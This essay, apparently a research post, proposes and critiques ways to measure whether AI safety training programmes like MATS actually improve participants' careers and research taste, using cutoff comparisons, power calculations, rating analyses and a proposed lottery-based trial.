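Suppose a course scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Eighteen months later, 55% of those who scored from 70 to 75 work full-time on AI safety, compared with 40% of those who scored from 65 to just under 70. Part of this gap would exist without the course, because people with higher scores do better anyway. If the share rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score, the two groups, whose average scores are about five points apart, would have differed by five percentage points. The course gets credit for the other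 ten. In general, for an outcome *Y* and a cut-off *c*,

effect = (average *Y* just above *c*) − (average *Y* just below *c*)

The analyst estimates each average by fitting a line to the people on that side and extending it to *c*.

This works only if nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. A selector who nudges a favourite from 69 to 71 breaks that assumption, because the favourite may have strengths that the score leaves out. The analyst also has to track what happens to rejected applicants as reliably as to admitted ones. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests using jobs and publications, which anyone can mostly look up, and recommends that programmes publish their definitions and analysis plan first. Ideally, whoever classifies the jobs wouldn't know who had been admitted.

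Rejected applicants also get training later. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the unsigned analysis of what look like MATS's records, counts 569 people who had applied before among about 2,200 applicants in 2026. Christopher Clay went through more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that over 10% had done another fellowship afterwards. The comparison would therefore measure the benefit of getting in this time, which is probably smaller than the benefit of training over no training.

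A further problem with MATS is that its mentors choose the fellows, so there is no single cut-off for admission. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection, roughly the top 600 applicants on the empirical track, by score, reached a final stage where mentors ranked the people they wanted. Mentors almost never ranked those near the bottom of that group. Scoring just above the line for the final stage therefore hardly changed anyone's chance of training, and a comparison there would show no effect even if MATS worked very well. A better comparison would be between the last people each mentor accepted and the first on that mentor's waiting list.

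The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. One organiser of ML4Good's courses objected that a cohort of 15 exists mainly for its best three members, whom this method leaves out. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible for getting a job, but a very able newcomer might still gain more from a good mentor than a borderline one would. A funder deciding whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70 does need to know about borderline applicants, because they would fill the extra places.

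### How many cohorts it would take

ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs, another research programme, takes 12 to 16. Only some of them will have been close to the cut-off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42.5% to 52.5%, a simple comparison needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.425 × 0.575 + 0.525 × 0.475] / 0.10² ≈ 390

people on each side. Fitting the lines roughly quadruples this if scores are evenly spread, because it is hard to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score.

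No single programme could manage that soon. But if all 17 ran two cohorts a year, each with ten people just above the line and ten just below, they would together have 340 on each side after one year and 1,530 after four and a half, which is about enough. Including data from past cohorts would shorten the wait. Pooling the results would show whether such programmes help on average, but not which of them do.

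### The ratings of 60 junior researchers

Thomas-Walters argues that small differences in score near the line mean little, and cites data on 60 junior researchers. The data come from a note by an anonymous senior researcher at the end of LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). The senior researcher listed junior people from meetings before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, guessed in retrospect how promising each had seemed on a ten-point scale, and then rated how promising they seemed at the time of writing the note. The ratings rose by 0.05 on average, and the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37.

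The average change is close to zero because rises and falls cancel out, as they would if 30 people had gone up by 1.4 points and 30 had gone down by 1.4. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 28 of the 60 people moved by more than one point and about nine by more than two. Those are big moves when most scores were between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest current ratings had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

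These data show how unreliable first impressions are, but they don't measure the effect of training, because nobody recorded who had taken a course. A rating of promise already allows for expected progress, so someone who learned a lot could keep the same score. The researcher guessed the earlier ratings after learning how people had turned out, which may have made the first impressions seem more reliable than they were. People with low initial ratings tended to rise, as usually happens when the first measurement is noisy. A programme that retested only its weakest students would see their scores rise for this reason alone.

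Application scores may be somewhat better than impressions from one meeting. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another page of the unsigned analysis, reports that applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Its summary gives the figure as less than 25%, which contradicts two of these. Everyone in those cohorts had already been admitted, so applications would probably predict ratings better across the whole pool of applicants. Among people close to the admission cutoff, though, the order may be mostly luck, as Thomas-Walters's method requires.

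### MATS's reply

In replies to the audit, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them publicly. Kidd expects that it has also investigated other large grantees. Kidd thinks these investigations could be better than an outside study because judging whether safety research helped takes expertise. Nobody can directly observe a fall in existential risk, and researchers still disagree about whether training models on people's ratings has been good or bad for safety. Kidd later agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought hiring one would be hard.

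Kidd explained that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have entered the field anyway. It picks the strongest applicants and gives them a mentor, colleagues and computing power. They would presumably take a better option, such as a permanent job, if they had one. In the 2024 alumni survey, 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Some alumni started organisations. In answers that MATS published, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without the programme, and another that the research agenda behind Timaeus, another organisation, probably came more than a year sooner because of it.

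Other readers suggested choosing fellows by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd objected that AGI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and that strong mentors are scarcer than strong fellows. MATS's mentors are unpaid and want to work with the people they choose. The programme's most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd was open to easier methods, such as having experts judge fellows' final research, and said that MATS was working on an updated analysis of its impact.

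The objection to a lottery is reasonable for MATS, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which would use past decisions and wouldn't require any mentor to take a different fellow. A programme that aims to get people into the field sooner also still needs a comparison, because the claim that someone started work nine months early depends on when they would otherwise have started. Thomas-Walters pointed out that speed of entry may be easier to study than whether people enter the field at all, because an analyst can compare how long fellows and near-misses took to get their first safety job.

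The unpublished investigations may be excellent, but applicants and other funders can't learn from them. Grantmakers also mainly want to know which available grant is best, and they can decide that without measuring how much a fellowship teaches.

### What mentors' ratings measure

Jobs and publications don't show whether anyone's judgment has improved. MATS tried to measure this more directly in 2023 by asking mentors to rate the depth, breadth and taste of each fellow's research. Mentors also rated how strongly they supported the research continuing, on a ten-point scale where 5 meant they were unsure. The average was 8.1, and 46% of projects got a 9 or a 10.

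One mentor said they had given sevens and eights to people they were excited about, and felt bad about giving more unless it was clearly justified. Another mentor might give the same work a nine. The ratings also came only at the end, from people who had helped shape the research, so we can't use the scores to separate what fellows learned from what they brought with them or what their mentors did.

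The following winter, MATS had alumni grade fellows' research plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. Using alumni instead of the fellows' mentors is an improvement, but nobody can say how much of the 76 came from the programme without comparing these plans with the fellows' earlier ones or with plans by untrained people.

*Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analyses ratings from four later cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each. It appears on the same unsigned website, whose origin remains unconfirmed. The site dates the analysis to 10 May 2026 and describes the data as anonymised. Mentors rated fellows' domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not their taste.

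A single factor, the weighted average of these four ratings that captures the most variation, explained 60% to 69% of the variation in them. If the ratings were uncorrelated, it would explain 25%. If every pair correlates at *r*, it explains (1 + 3*r*)/4, so 60% to 69% implies correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59. A fellow with high marks for domain skill therefore usually got high marks for commitment too.

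The website's analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark. But able people may really be better at several things, and the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. MATS could find out by having different people rate each quality from different material. A second factor explained another 21% to 23%, more than would be expected if mentors had recorded only an overall impression, so the four ratings are not quite interchangeable.

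If mentors had rated taste as well, their ratings would probably have reflected the same overall impression. A fellow's taste score could then rise just because the mentor had come to like or trust them. Giving people a task and marking their answers would be safer.

### MATS's research-taste test

Many of MATS's mentors apparently used such a task in 2026, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 applicants. When an applicant whom mentors ranked was compared with one they didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher score in 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The ordinary application score did about as well (62%), yet the two scores were almost unrelated. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that using both raised the figure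 to 67%, but that gain could be due to chance.

*Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that the test's two parts correlated at 0.64, so the test seems to measure something fairly consistently. It is less clear that it measures taste. The mentors' rankings show whom they wanted to work with, and some mentors may have seen the test scores before deciding. Nobody can yet compare the scores with how well the fellows did research.

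Twenty-four applicants were also labelled as cheats for misusing AI tools in the test. They averaged 64 points, the same as the honest applicants in the top category. Anyone who repeats such a test should therefore supervise it, because otherwise it may measure a language model's taste instead of the applicants'.

### A feasible test of whether taste transfers

A test of training needs people who want the training but don't get it yet. The organisers of a large online course could find them more easily than MATS could, because the course doesn't depend on mentors choosing their students. If 130 applicants were good enough, a lottery could give half of them a place now and the other half a place in a year, and the organisers would explain this before anyone applied. A year is a long wait, but selective programmes turn most of their applicants away altogether.

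Several laboratories supply proposals for small experiments that they have run but not yet published. Some have a flaw like the one in the Alice experiment and others are sound. The instructions don't mention flaws, and at least half of the proposals are on subjects outside the course. Before the course, everyone spends two supervised hours assessing six proposals without AI. They write down whether the team should run each experiment, what they would change and why. They also give probabilities for 20 results, and the organisers mark these probabilities with the Brier score.

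After the course, both groups do the same with six new proposals and 20 new predictions. Half of each group gets set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half gets the reverse, so that an easier second set isn't mistaken for learning. Everyone also takes a short quiz on terms both times.

An editor then rewrites every answer in plain words, because the course's vocabulary could reveal who had been trained. Experienced researchers mark the written reasons without knowing who wrote them or when, looking for reasons that should change the team's decision. Other judges mark a sample of the answers in their original wording, to show how much the vocabulary impresses judges.

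Judges will disagree, often for reasons that can be addressed. In the study by Baig and colleagues, 17% of researchers' disagreements about proposals arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Discussion in pairs did not by itself raise agreement with colleagues outside the pair, which was 53% before and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% for judgments in which researchers had strong confidence. The judges in this test should therefore mark alone, discuss, revise and record how sure they are.

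The marking is manageable, since two judges who each spend two minutes on every answer would need about 100 hours between them to mark 12 answers from each of 130 people. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.6, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, the average in the journal-club trials, would take about 450 people in each group.

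Six months later, the organisers pay everyone to estimate the computing costs of ten proposed experiments. Two have serious flaws, and the organisers count how many participants point them out without being asked, which is close to the behaviour that matters in a research team. The organisers can withhold the purpose of the task because participants agreed at the start to learn it only afterwards. At the end of the year, before the second group starts the course, judges who don't know who has taken it compare projects that participants chose themselves. The organisers also record any other training participants have had.

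They shouldn't rely on citations. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) used how quickly papers gain citations to test models' taste, but they suspect that this measure is flawed.

| How the trained group compares with the group still waiting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Better on the quiz, but no better at decisions, predictions, plain-language reasons or finding flaws | They learned vocabulary alone |
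| Better reasons, but only on subjects in the course | They gained knowledge that didn't transfer |
| Closer to the judges' decisions, but no better at predicting results or finding flaws | They may have learned the judges' opinions |
| Better reasons on new subjects, and more flaws pointed out unprompted six months later | They developed taste that transfers |

The clearest sign that the training taught only vocabulary would be that the trained group got higher marks for their original answers but not for the versions rewritten by the editor. But the organisers should decide in advance what size of gain would be too small to matter. With 65 people in each group, an observed gain of 0.05 standard deviations would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.3, which would rule out a large improvement in judgment but not a modest one.
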